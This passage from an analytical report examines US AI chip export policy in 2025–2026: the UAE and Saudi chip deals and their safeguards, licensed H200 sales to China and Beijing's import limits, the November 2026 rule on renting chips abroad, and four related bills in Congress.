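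Under the diffusion rule, Washington listed 18 favoured allies. Belfield's agreement would instead give India or Saudi Arabia conditions it could meet, which would reduce American discretion. But he notes that the agreement needs only a handful of chip-supplying countries to work, so those countries would have the most say over the conditions. He concedes that others might see the agreement as an unfair division between haves and have-nots, a complaint critics also make about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He responds to the objection that it would antagonise China by pointing out that the present controls offer China no way to regain access to the chips.

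Later evidence has weakened Belfield's answer on smuggling. He wrote in September 2024 that most assessments found diversion to be small and insignificant, but later estimates of smuggling into China reach hundreds of thousands of chips. The registry and location checks would therefore have to work well for the promise of legal access to matter much.

Inspections would also be slow to arrange. The International Atomic Energy Agency took thirteen years from its founding to settle on a model inspection agreement. Belfield notes that in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. American AI companies could raise the same objection. Nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so an agency that could not enter these companies' data centres would miss most of what it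 was meant to check.

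## The Gulf chip deals

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have the money and electricity for very large AI data centres, but under the 2023 rule exporters needed a licence from BIS to send them advanced chips. Both governments have since bargained with Washington over how many chips they can have and what they must do in return.

### G42 breaks with China

The Emirati bargain began with G42, an Abu Dhabi company that leads the country's AI projects. G42 owned stakes in Chinese companies and used Huawei equipment, so American officials worried that chips sold to it would end up serving China. To win their trust, G42 sold the stakes and removed the equipment. The Emirati side reportedly removed Chinese staff too, according to Profit by Pakistan Today's *US clears $1 billion Nvidia chip sales to Gulf state–backed AI firms* (2025).

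In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion partnership with G42. The companies drew up an accompanying "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" in consultation with the US and UAE governments. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the agreement as a set of binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI.

G42 gave up its Chinese ties before Washington had promised it chips in large numbers. Supporters of the later deals can cite the break as proof that American chips draw the Gulf away from China. It supports the licence requirement at least as well, because G42 was trying to satisfy a government that could refuse to let it have the chips.

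### What the governments announced in May 2025

Donald Trump visited the Gulf the same week that BIS abandoned the diffusion rule and its quotas. On 15 May 2025, he and the Emirati president unveiled plans for a 10-square-mile, 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build it and American companies would help run it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first phase is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, whose partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia.

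The public summary of the agreement between the two governments, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is a few paragraphs long. It covers the campus, security standards, easier approval of Emirati investments in the United States and a joint working group, but gives no number of chips. The best-known figure in the press is a limit of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going directly to G42 (Middle East AI News, *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*). If each chip had a TPP of 36,000, one year's imports would have filled about 23 of the diffusion rule's national quotas.

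In return, the UAE promised to match its domestic spending on AI infrastructure with investment in the United States. Its embassy puts the wider investment pledge, which also covers energy and manufacturing, at $1.4 trillion over ten years. That would take roughly a quarter of the country's economic output each year, so the pledge is better read as an ambition.

The Saudi party to the deal is Humain, an AI company that the kingdom launched the same month. The Saudi sovereign wealth fund owns it, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it. Nvidia planned to supply Humain with hundreds of thousands of chips over five years, starting with 18,000 Blackwell chips, as The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports. Humain also plans a 500-megawatt data centre for Elon Musk's xAI, according to Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales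 to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025). When the crown prince visited Washington in November 2025, he raised the amount Saudi Arabia pledged to invest in the United States from $600 billion to $1 trillion.

### How much is running

During that visit, on 19 November, the Commerce Department approved the first large sales to the two companies. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, which are Blackwell chips. Measured by TPP, 35,000 Blackwell chips equal at least 80,000 H100s, about the size of Huawei's Horinger data centre. Each company's allowance is only about a third of what G42 would reportedly get in a single year. Earlier that month, Microsoft had received approval to ship chips to the UAE.

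| Stage | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5 GW campus, starting with 1 GW | Over 6 GW of data centres by 2034 |
| Licensed | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42, plus Microsoft's chips; approved buyers have needed no licence since July 2026 | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain |
| Shipped | First batch by May 2026, size not given | Deliveries under way by February 2026, size not given |
| Switched on | First 200 MW due in 2026, not confirmed by late October | First 14 MW of the newest order due by the end of 2026 |

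The first part of Humain's newest order, from October 2026, is for about 6,000 Blackwell chips using 14 megawatts, or 2.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, G42's 35,000 chips would need about 82 megawatts, less than half of the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi. A full gigawatt would power about 430,000 chips, with the compute of roughly a million H100s, nearly as much as Anthropic used in December 2025.

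Official statements differ on how much of the campus will be ready in 2026. In May 2025 the Emirati ambassador to Washington promised 200 megawatts that year (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). His embassy now promises 500 megawatts in 2026 on its website. In May 2026 he expected the first 200 "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). Ata, in *UAE receives first batch of advanced American AI chips*, covered the same speech and reported the first delivery of chips, but gave no number. According to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, progress on the 200 megawatts was still unclear by late October and the rest of the campus existed only as plans.

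Some Saudi capacity may already be in use. The California video company Luma AI told Semafor in February 2026 that it would start using Saudi compute within weeks (*Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*). At the time, Humain expected to need 400,000 chips over four years. Its October order covers about 27,000, of which 21,000 would not arrive until mid-2027 and still depended on final agreements.

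### A rule for one country

BIS went much further for the UAE on 10 July 2026, when its rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) moved the country out of the missile technology group and into A:5, a group of mostly close allies. The UAE is the only A:5 member outside the multilateral export control regimes, according to The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items*. Saudi Arabia is not in A:5 and still needs licences.

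The rule didn't open the UAE to every buyer. An exporter can skip the licence only if the company receiving the chips and everyone using them are on an approved list, which has three parts:

- **Emirati government agencies**, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors.
- **G42 and its subsidiary Core42**, whose approval runs out on 6 April 2027. To stay on the list they must become "U.S. companies", a phrase the rule does not define, or apply again.
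- **Eight American companies** and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Other companies can apply to join. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense Department normally helps review export licences, but the rule gives it no role in this decision.

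The rule sets no limit on the number of chips. Until July, BIS could count the chips in each licence application and refuse the next application. It has given up that check for approved buyers and now relies mainly on choosing the right buyers and monitoring what they do.

### How the safeguards are meant to work

The first safeguard is that American companies help run the campus. A company such as Microsoft has its own staff and security systems on site, and it could lose far more than one data centre if it allowed chips to be diverted.

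The second limits who can use the chips. The Commerce Department's May 2025 announcement reserves the campus for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and other approved cloud providers. Those providers must check their customers under identity rules that the two governments promised to strengthen together. A Chinese company could still try to rent through a front company, so the protection depends on how well providers investigate the people behind an account. Approved providers must still meet the November 2026 licence requirement for renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

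Al Otaiba's statement describes a "Regulated Technology Environment", in which approved Emirati organisations follow physical and cybersecurity rules to protect the chips, with regular audits, outside validation and oversight by both governments. The diffusion rule listed detailed security requirements, including for windows and guards' response time, but the July 2026 rule contains no such list.

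G42 is also testing a monitoring system that it calls the Common Operating Picture. According to the embassy, the system uses cryptography to track every workload and every token (a fragment of text that a model reads or writes), and shows American partners in real time who is using the chips. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, praised the system but called it voluntary. If it works as described, it could reveal misuse of chips that never leave the building, which an inspector who counts chips twice a year would miss. But it is a pilot, and the company being monitored is building it.

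If a company broke the terms, BIS could refuse it further licences, remove it from the approved list or put it on the Entity List. The Commerce Department made its November 2025 approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but its statement doesn't specify the requirements or the penalty for failing to meet them. BIS could also decline to renew G42's approval when it expires in April 2027, without having to prove a breach. None of these measures would bring back chips already in Abu Dhabi. Cutting off G42 would also hurt OpenAI and Oracle, which are building Stargate UAE with it, so Washington might hesitate.

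### What the deals could gain

Supporters want the Gulf to build on American technology. The Commerce Department said the approvals would promote "continued American AI dominance". The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the policy as "Compute Diplomacy" and counts the precedent it sets as one of the benefits to the United States. Mohammed Soliman of the same institute expects Gulf data centres to spread American AI across the Middle East, Africa and South Asia faster than China can spread its own. The campus is within 3,200 kilometres of nearly half the world's people, and this proximity reduces delay if it is used to answer users' questions.

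Al Otaiba says that his country is "not hedging", and for now it has little opportunity to, because so few Huawei chips are available to foreign buyers. The threat to buy Chinese chips instead could become stronger in the 2030s, when today's data centres will need new chips.

The energy argument is also somewhat overstated. At full size the campus would use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, so the country can't rely on spare capacity to power it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that delay costs a data centre more than expensive electricity does, so the Gulf's real advantage may be that its governments can approve land, power and money quickly. Opening 200 megawatts by the end of 2026 would take 19 months from the announcement, compared with about 24 for a typical American project half that size.

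### Leaks, theft and rulers

Critics fear that the chips will be diverted to China. In the known cases, smugglers mostly worked through front companies and resellers, and it would be harder to take thousands of chips out of a guarded data center that Microsoft or Oracle helps run. Chips that Emirati agencies keep on their own sites are a bigger worry, because the American companies wouldn't be there to monitor them.

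Theft of model weights may be more serious, because OpenAI has to keep a copy of its model in Abu Dhabi to serve users from there. Withdrawing the diffusion rule also left the United States without an export control specifically on weights. A company that protects its models well could probably protect them in Abu Dhabi, but it would have one more site to defend, in a country whose government might want a copy.

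The hardest objection to the deals is that both countries are monarchies where courts, elections and the press do little to check the ruler. The July rule lets the Emirati armed forces and other agencies import advanced chips without a licence, even though one of the original purposes of the American controls was to limit surveillance.

However, a limit on chip numbers would do little to prevent surveillance. Suppose a government wanted to use a 70-billion-parameter model to read 100 messages a day from each of the UAE's roughly 11 million residents, at 50 tokens a message. The model would have to process about 640,000 tokens a second. At about 140 billion operations per token, that would take around 135 H100s running at a third of their top 8-bit speed. Any government in the Gulf could have afforded that without a deal. The deals add the chance to train leading models or run enormous numbers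 of them, which could matter for military power and for the kind of coup that Davidson and his colleagues describe.

Critics of the diffusion rule's list of 18 favoured allies wanted compute to reach more countries, while critics of the Gulf deals want to keep it away from autocrats, which in practice means leaving more of it in the United States and allied democracies. Both groups worry about concentrated power. The deals do not fully satisfy even the first group, because the campus is reserved mainly for the American companies that already own most of the world's compute. How much the deals should worry the second group depends largely on how many chips G42 and the Emirati government control themselves, a number the July rule doesn't limit.

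### What the war with Iran changed

The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026. Iran then attacked Amazon cloud sites and named the Abu Dhabi campus as a target. Until then, the debate over chip security in the Gulf had mostly been about spying and smuggling. The war added the risk that missiles would destroy computers that American companies depend on.

As a result, the UAE now plans to build a network of smaller, hardened sites instead of one big campus, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters. A single strike would then destroy less, but guards and auditors would have more places to cover. The danger remains and extends to Saudi Arabia, where a Houthi attack on Riyadh's main airport killed at least 13 people on 10 October. The diffusion rule's 7% limit for any one middle-tier country would also have capped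 how much compute an American cloud company could lose in one war, whether or not BIS intended this.

The war helped the UAE politically. Helberg said in March that it made the two countries' AI working group "even more meaningful", The National (2026) reported. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security gave the UAE's support for the operation as one of its reasons for easing the controls in July. That support shows that the UAE is a useful ally against Iran, but it is much weaker evidence of whether G42 would keep a Chinese customer off its chips.

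### A settlement made country by country

The Trump administration settled the dispute by making deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, with a special rule for the UAE and licences for Saudi Arabia. It has not published general conditions under which other countries, such as India or Brazil, could earn the same treatment.

Such deals invite suspicion of favouritism. In the July rule, BIS promised to "favorably review" chip exports to the UAE that involve MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by a company linked to Trump's family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. The payment doesn't prove that MGX bought favourable treatment, but BIS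 gave no reason for singling out the firm, and a published standard for all investors would have raised fewer doubts.

Outsiders still can't check much of what the deals involve. Officials announced the first chip delivery to the UAE without saying how many chips it included. When the US government approved Humain's chips in November 2025, it did not disclose the safeguards Saudi Arabia had accepted. The figure of 500,000 chips a year appears in neither the published framework nor the July rule, so it isn't clear whether it still limits anyone.

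## Selling chips to China: the H20, the H200 and Blackwell

While Washington was settling terms for the Gulf, it was bargaining over chip sales to China. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, allowed them again for a share of the revenue, and then offered China the H200, which has nearly seven times the processing power. It never allowed sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. By November 2026, Beijing was blocking many of the chips Washington had approved, and Nvidia had stopped sending them.

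### The H20, stopped and then released

Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay under the 2023 thresholds, but in April 2025 the administration stopped its sale to China. Jeff Smith and Bryan Burack of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, describe what followed in the Washington Examiner's *Supercharging China’s AI capabilities would be a mistake* (2025). In July Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, went to the White House and persuaded Donald Trump to lift the ban. The Commerce Department was slow to issue the licences, so Huang went back. In August Trump agreed to speed them up if the government got 15% of the sales.

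The payment did nothing for security, because a chip that helps China's army helps it just as much after Nvidia has paid the US Treasury 15%. If the chip doesn't help the army, there was little reason to block its sale in April. The payment was also legally awkward, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge for considering a licence application.

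Beijing then banned Chinese companies from buying the H20 and a second Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, because it wanted them to use Chinese processors. According to Smith and Burack, Beijing remained open to importing the B30A, a much more powerful Blackwell chip that Nvidia was reportedly developing for China. Chinese officials seem to have rejected the chips that Huawei or another Chinese company could replace, without ruling out imports of the others.

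Nvidia asked Washington for permission to sell Blackwell chips in China, but the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Trump instead announced on 8 December 2025 that Chinese customers could buy the older H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, JD Supra reports.

### How the chips compare

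The B200 is a standard Blackwell data-centre chip. The table also includes the limits BIS set in January 2026 for chips it would consider licensing for China.

| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 141 | 4,800 |
| *January 2026 limit* | *under 21,000* | *none* | *under 6,500* |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 180 | about 8,000 |

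The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's processing power but reads its memory only 1.2 times as fast. It is therefore far better for training models but only slightly better for answering a single user. The B200 has 2.3 times the H200's processing power and 1.7 times its memory bandwidth.

The H200 is two generations behind Rubin, Nvidia's newest chip family, so selling it to China comes close to the "sliding scale" that Jake Sullivan rejected in 2022. Sullivan told the New York Times that the decision to sell it was "nuts" and that "we are literally handing away our advantage", according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026).

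### What the January 2026 rule required

BIS put Trump's decision into effect on 15 January 2026. To get a case-by-case review, an exporter had to show that its chip was under both limits in the table. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, and BIS seems to have set the TPP limit just above that, much as it had based the 2022 thresholds on the A100.

The chip also had to be on sale in the United States already, and shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers for use in the United States. If American customers had received 800,000 H200s for domestic use, at most 400,000 could go to China and Macau. A chip that Nvidia designed only for China could not qualify because it would have no American sales. But the cap is calculated separately for each product and excludes the Blackwell and Rubin chips that American companies buy, so it doesn't determine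 the balance of computing power between the two countries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the conditions should keep China's advanced computing from exceeding "the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States", a much more modest goal than Sullivan's.

Exporters also had to certify that production for China would not take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. Smith and Burack had raised this problem in October 2025, quoting Huang's remark that "everything is sold out". Nvidia later tried to walk back the remark.

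Before each shipment, an independent laboratory based in the United States had to test the processing power, memory and links to other chips in a sample of the chips. The laboratory could choose the sample itself, and it could not have a financial interest in the sale or be under Chinese control. The test would catch a chip that was faster than its licence allowed, but it could not show who would use the chip in China.

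To keep the chips from China's military, BIS relied on checks by the buyer and the exporter. The exporter had to certify that the sale did not break the rules on military users. It also had to list any remote users that were based, or had a parent company based, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. The application had to describe the buyer's physical security and how it screened its customers. Verification was the rule's weakest safeguard against military use. BIS promised to confirm the certifications routinely, but American officials can inspect a data centre in China only if the Chinese government lets them.

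The government collected the 25% fee as a tariff. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), only exports from the United States got the new case-by-case review, and chips sent to China from anywhere else still faced a presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so each chip bound for China had to enter the United States first. Those imports were subject to a new tariff with the same performance thresholds as the export rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Routing the chips through the United States let the laboratory test them. It also let the government collect its share as an import tax, which the Constitution allows, although Brookings reports that some commentators still considered it an illegal charge for a licence.

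### How much computing power was at stake

In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express, which cites Reuters. The chips count as 600,000 H100-equivalents and would have added almost a third to the nearly 1.9 million that Epoch AI's figures imply China had at the end of 2025. They also equal about two-thirds of what Epoch expected Huawei to produce in 2026.

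The earlier formula for the delay from a chip shortage gives a rough estimate of the effect. If a country's compute grows by a third, its delay shrinks by ln(1.33)/ln(4), or about 0.2 years (two to three months), however far behind it started. This is probably an overestimate, because China's stock kept growing during 2026, so the same 600,000 chips would have been a smaller share of it.

The H200s matter less for running models than for training them. Epoch AI's figures imply that Chinese buyers got about 1.5 million H20s before the April 2025 ban. The 600,000 H200s have nearly three times as much processing power as those H20s combined, but half as much memory bandwidth. A Chinese agency that wanted to run existing models for surveillance could already do a great deal with H20s, so it had much less to gain from the H200 than a developer that wanted to train a leading model.

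### The case for selling

Huang made his case to two House committees on 1 December 2026, in a statement that CBS News printed in full as *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*. He argued that restrictions on American suppliers can give Huawei "a protected home market", where it can grow and develop rival standards before exporting them. He compared this with 5G mobile networks, where he thinks America mistakenly let China lead. Huang accepted that national security should limit sales, and that America should get the best chips first and more of them than any other country.

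The argument about dependence rests largely on software. Chinese engineers who use Nvidia's chips write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and would have to rework them for Huawei's chips, so switching gets harder as they write more. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial services company Gavekal, compared Nvidia to a drug dealer and said that once Chinese buyers are hooked, "we have power over them", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

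The government made a milder version of the case. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security."

China's dependence on American chips gives Washington power only if Washington might cut off the supply, but customers who expect a cutoff will look for another supplier. Chinese companies had seen Washington halt H20 sales in April 2025, allow them again in July and add a surcharge in August. Those reversals gave them a stronger reason to avoid American chips than a speech by a Chinese official could have.

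Chinese developers depended on Nvidia even without the H200. In late November 2026, CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a republished Financial Times report, said that China's leading laboratories still relied heavily on Nvidia's processors for their flagship models, especially in the early stages of training. Many of them rented the chips abroad. They used Nvidia because its chips were better, and legal sales would not change that. At most, sales could prolong the dependence by giving Chinese engineers less reason to fix the problems with Huawei's chips. That effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

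Sales to China could also pay for American research, but Nvidia hardly needs the money. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China, about 2% of its total revenue of $115.8 billion. Huang has valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion. Even if that is an annual figure and Nvidia won the whole market, its revenue would rise by only about a tenth from its current annual rate.

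The claim that sales would slow Huawei is also weak for now. Shortages of memory and good processors limit Huawei's output, and selling an H200 to Alibaba doesn't reduce that output unless one of Huawei's Ascend chips goes unsold. The claim will become stronger if Huawei overcomes its shortages and has to compete for buyers, though Beijing could still protect Huawei by blocking imports.

### The case against

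Dario Amodei of Anthropic rejected the dependence argument in a blog post in January 2026. "We cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips," he wrote, because China was determined to build its own industry either way. He thought this would take many years, and that American chips would give China a big boost in the meantime.

Smith and Burack expect China to buy American chips until Huawei catches up and then stop buying from Nvidia. They point out that China has spent over $150 billion on its chip industry since 2014, and that in 2020 Xi Jinping personally told officials and companies to replace foreign technology. They also report that DeepSeek delayed a model because of persistent technical problems training it on Chinese chips. If so, a shortage of Nvidia chips was still slowing a leading Chinese developer in 2025.

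Members of Congress mostly talk about China's military. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said in December 2026 that Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China, including some to Chinese military companies (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". In the House, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, blamed the administration for failing to vet H200 applications carefully and reject them (Gioino 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*).

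The military argument against selling chips to China is weaker than it seems, because the Chinese army may get priority access to the chips already in the country, and small cyber operations need few chips. Additional chips would matter more to an army that wanted to use AI across all its forces, or to a spy agency attacking thousands of targets at once.

The objection is strongest for training leading models. A company with 10,000 H200s would take most of a year to perform 10^26 operations, the diffusion rule's threshold for controlling a model, if the chips ran at a third of their top 16-bit speed. All 600,000 of the chips in Hong Kong could do it in about six days if they could all work together. No company would get them all, but a few buyers with 100,000 chips apiece could each train such a model in about five weeks.

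### Does the answer depend on superintelligence?

Sullivan and Tal Feldman argued in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 that many decisions about chip controls depend on how near superintelligence is. According to Brookings' summary, they asked whether AI would "accelerate toward superintelligence" or "plateau for an extended period". If superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy quickly, and China is racing at full speed, they would tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability". A lead of a few months could then decide which country reaches superintelligence first, and no plausible loss of revenue would outweigh that.

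In a reply published in February 2026, Brookings accepts that strict controls might make sense if superintelligence were imminent, but argues that progress had slowed. Bigger models were bringing only modest improvements, and the leading ones had become hard to tell apart except by price and ease of use. Z.ai had built GLM-5, which was about as good at coding as American models, entirely on Chinese chips. Brookings argues that in these conditions strict controls would shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to increasingly capable Chinese suppliers.

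The forecast behind this reply soon looked wrong. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra are hard to reconcile with the view that AI had stopped becoming more capable, though they don't show that superintelligence is close.

The reply would have a problem even if progress had stalled. Selling to Chinese companies makes them more capable if they need Nvidia's chips, and won't make them dependent if they can build competitive models on Chinese chips alone. The sales bring the benefits their supporters promise only if Chinese chips are good enough to threaten Nvidia's market but poor enough that Chinese customers keep buying from Nvidia. That could be true for a few years while Huawei catches up, but it's a narrow basis for a lasting policy.

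Sullivan and Feldman's question also matters less for misuse by hackers and terrorists, who could do serious harm with a model well short of superintelligence.

### What Beijing let in

The administration had expected Chinese companies to welcome the H200. On the day BIS released its rule, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had said China was "rejecting" the chip. By late February none had been delivered, because American security reviews and China's import rules were both unfinished.

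By May the United States had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. In August, however, Nvidia told investors that the Chinese government had restricted some H200 sales. Several large internet companies each got about 10,000 H200s, according to Financial Express, but Beijing, which wanted companies to use domestic processors, held up far more in Hong Kong.

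The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $25,000 each, the price Epoch AI uses for an H100, the chips would be worth $15 billion, more than six times the licensed sales to China that Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales in other quarters or not recorded them yet, or the figure may be too high. If it is too high, so is the estimate of how much the chips would add to China's computing power.

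Critics of the controls have long argued that denying chips to China pushes it to make its own. But when Washington offered better chips, China kept many of them out and continued to push its companies towards domestic ones. This suggests that by 2026 its drive for self-sufficiency did not depend on the ban. The drive may still owe something to earlier bans, since a government that has lost access to foreign chips once has good reason to expect it to happen again. Relaxing the controls for a year did not undo the drive, although supporters of selling chips assume that it would.

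China's import limits also weaken the claim that selling it American chips slows Huawei. Beijing can let in American chips where its own companies fall short and block them where Huawei needs customers. China then gets the extra computing power while Huawei keeps most of its protected market.

### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it was "no longer shipping" licensed H200s and related products to China, and it left them out of its sales forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, made the announcement five days after Huang resigned. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the halt raised doubts about the future of the licensing arrangement.

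Beijing's import limits are one possible explanation, since there is little point in shipping more chips if they will be held in Hong Kong. Political pressure is another, since BIS had released its rule on rented chips the day before the announcement, and Nvidia's board set up a committee on national security and export controls the same day.

The board reinstated Huang on 23 November after Trump intervened, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026). Huang resumed defending sales to China, but his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), did not explain the halt. He did abandon his old position on smuggling, telling senators on 3 December that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, as The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*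 reports.

The administration was divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in November that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips for China, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Trump's finances added to the suspicion. BBC Verify found at least 44 trades of Nvidia shares in his investment portfolios between January and September 2026, though the White House says others manage the portfolios independently.

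In a Fox News interview the week of the halt, Trump still suggested that China might get Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Nvidia's Rubin chips were already more advanced.

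## Renting chips abroad: Congress, and the rule of November 2026

While Washington blocked sales of Blackwell chips to China, a Chinese company could rent them in Malaysia. It would sign a contract with a data centre there, send its code and data over the internet, and get back a trained model. The chips stayed in Malaysia, so most of the industry assumed nobody needed a licence.

### Why renting looked legal

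BIS controls exports of goods, software and technology. According to WilmerHale, it had advised cloud companies that a business providing computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user. On that view, BIS controlled the chip but not the computing power its owner sold to others.

The 2023 rule made this less clear. It required a licence to send advanced chips to a third country if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not say whether a chip was "for" a company that only rented it, and companies assumed it wasn't. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top-ten importers of AI chips, as data centres there began serving Chinese customers. Some of the chips probably went on to China, but the article points out that a data centre had little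 reason to risk smuggling when it could apparently rent out the same chips legally. If so, closing the rental route could make smuggling more attractive.

In November 2026 BIS announced that many of these rentals had never been legal, and it invited violators to report themselves. It now reads the 2023 rule as covering any case where a Chinese company bought the chips or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. That reading is hard to reconcile with BIS's response to a warning about rented chips in 2023, when it asked the public for ideas. Nvidia seems to have been applying a similar test shortly before the announcement. Early that month it told data centre operators that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

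### How much China rents

Nobody has published a count of the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* reports the best figure, a forecast by the think tank IFP. Before the new rule, IFP expected rentals to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%. That smuggling share is far below Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, so the two groups may be counting differently.

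If the forecast is right, the usual estimates of China's computing power leave out a lot, because they count only chips that are in China or owned by Chinese companies. If rentals make up a third of the total, Chinese developers would have 50% more computing power than those estimates suggest. By the earlier formula, losing all the rented computing power would set them back by ln(1.5)/ln(4), or about 0.3 years (three to four months). The delay would probably be shorter in practice, since they could replace some of the rented chips with Huawei's or with smuggled ones.

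### Four bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act deals with renting most directly. It would give BIS explicit power to control access to American technology over a network, including through cloud services. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsored the bill, and BIS supported it. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but according to WilmerHale it had not become law by mid-November.

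The Chip Security Act is aimed at smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version the same month. It would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location, and exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. Nvidia objected to putting government-mandated controls in its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. The proposal also gave Beijing a reason to distrust American chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20.

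The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to show that no American customers were waiting for their advanced chips before selling them to China or another embargoed country. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backed it, as did Microsoft and Anthropic, which would both have benefited from getting chips first. Nvidia said that it already served American customers first and that the bill would solve a problem that didn't exist. The Senate included the bill in its annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final version that December. A month later BIS adopted a weaker form of the requirement in its conditions for H200 sales.

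Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote the AI OVERWATCH Act after Trump agreed to sell the H200. It would treat chip sales to China much like arms sales, giving Congress 30 days to review and block a licence, and would bar Blackwell sales for two years. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, opposed it, and conservative commentators campaigned against it online. Mast's committee still approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026. Its main power, blocking licences, may be weaker than it sounds, because the president can veto a resolution that blocks an arms sale, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

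All four bills had support from both parties but progressed slowly. Any bill that has not passed both houses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

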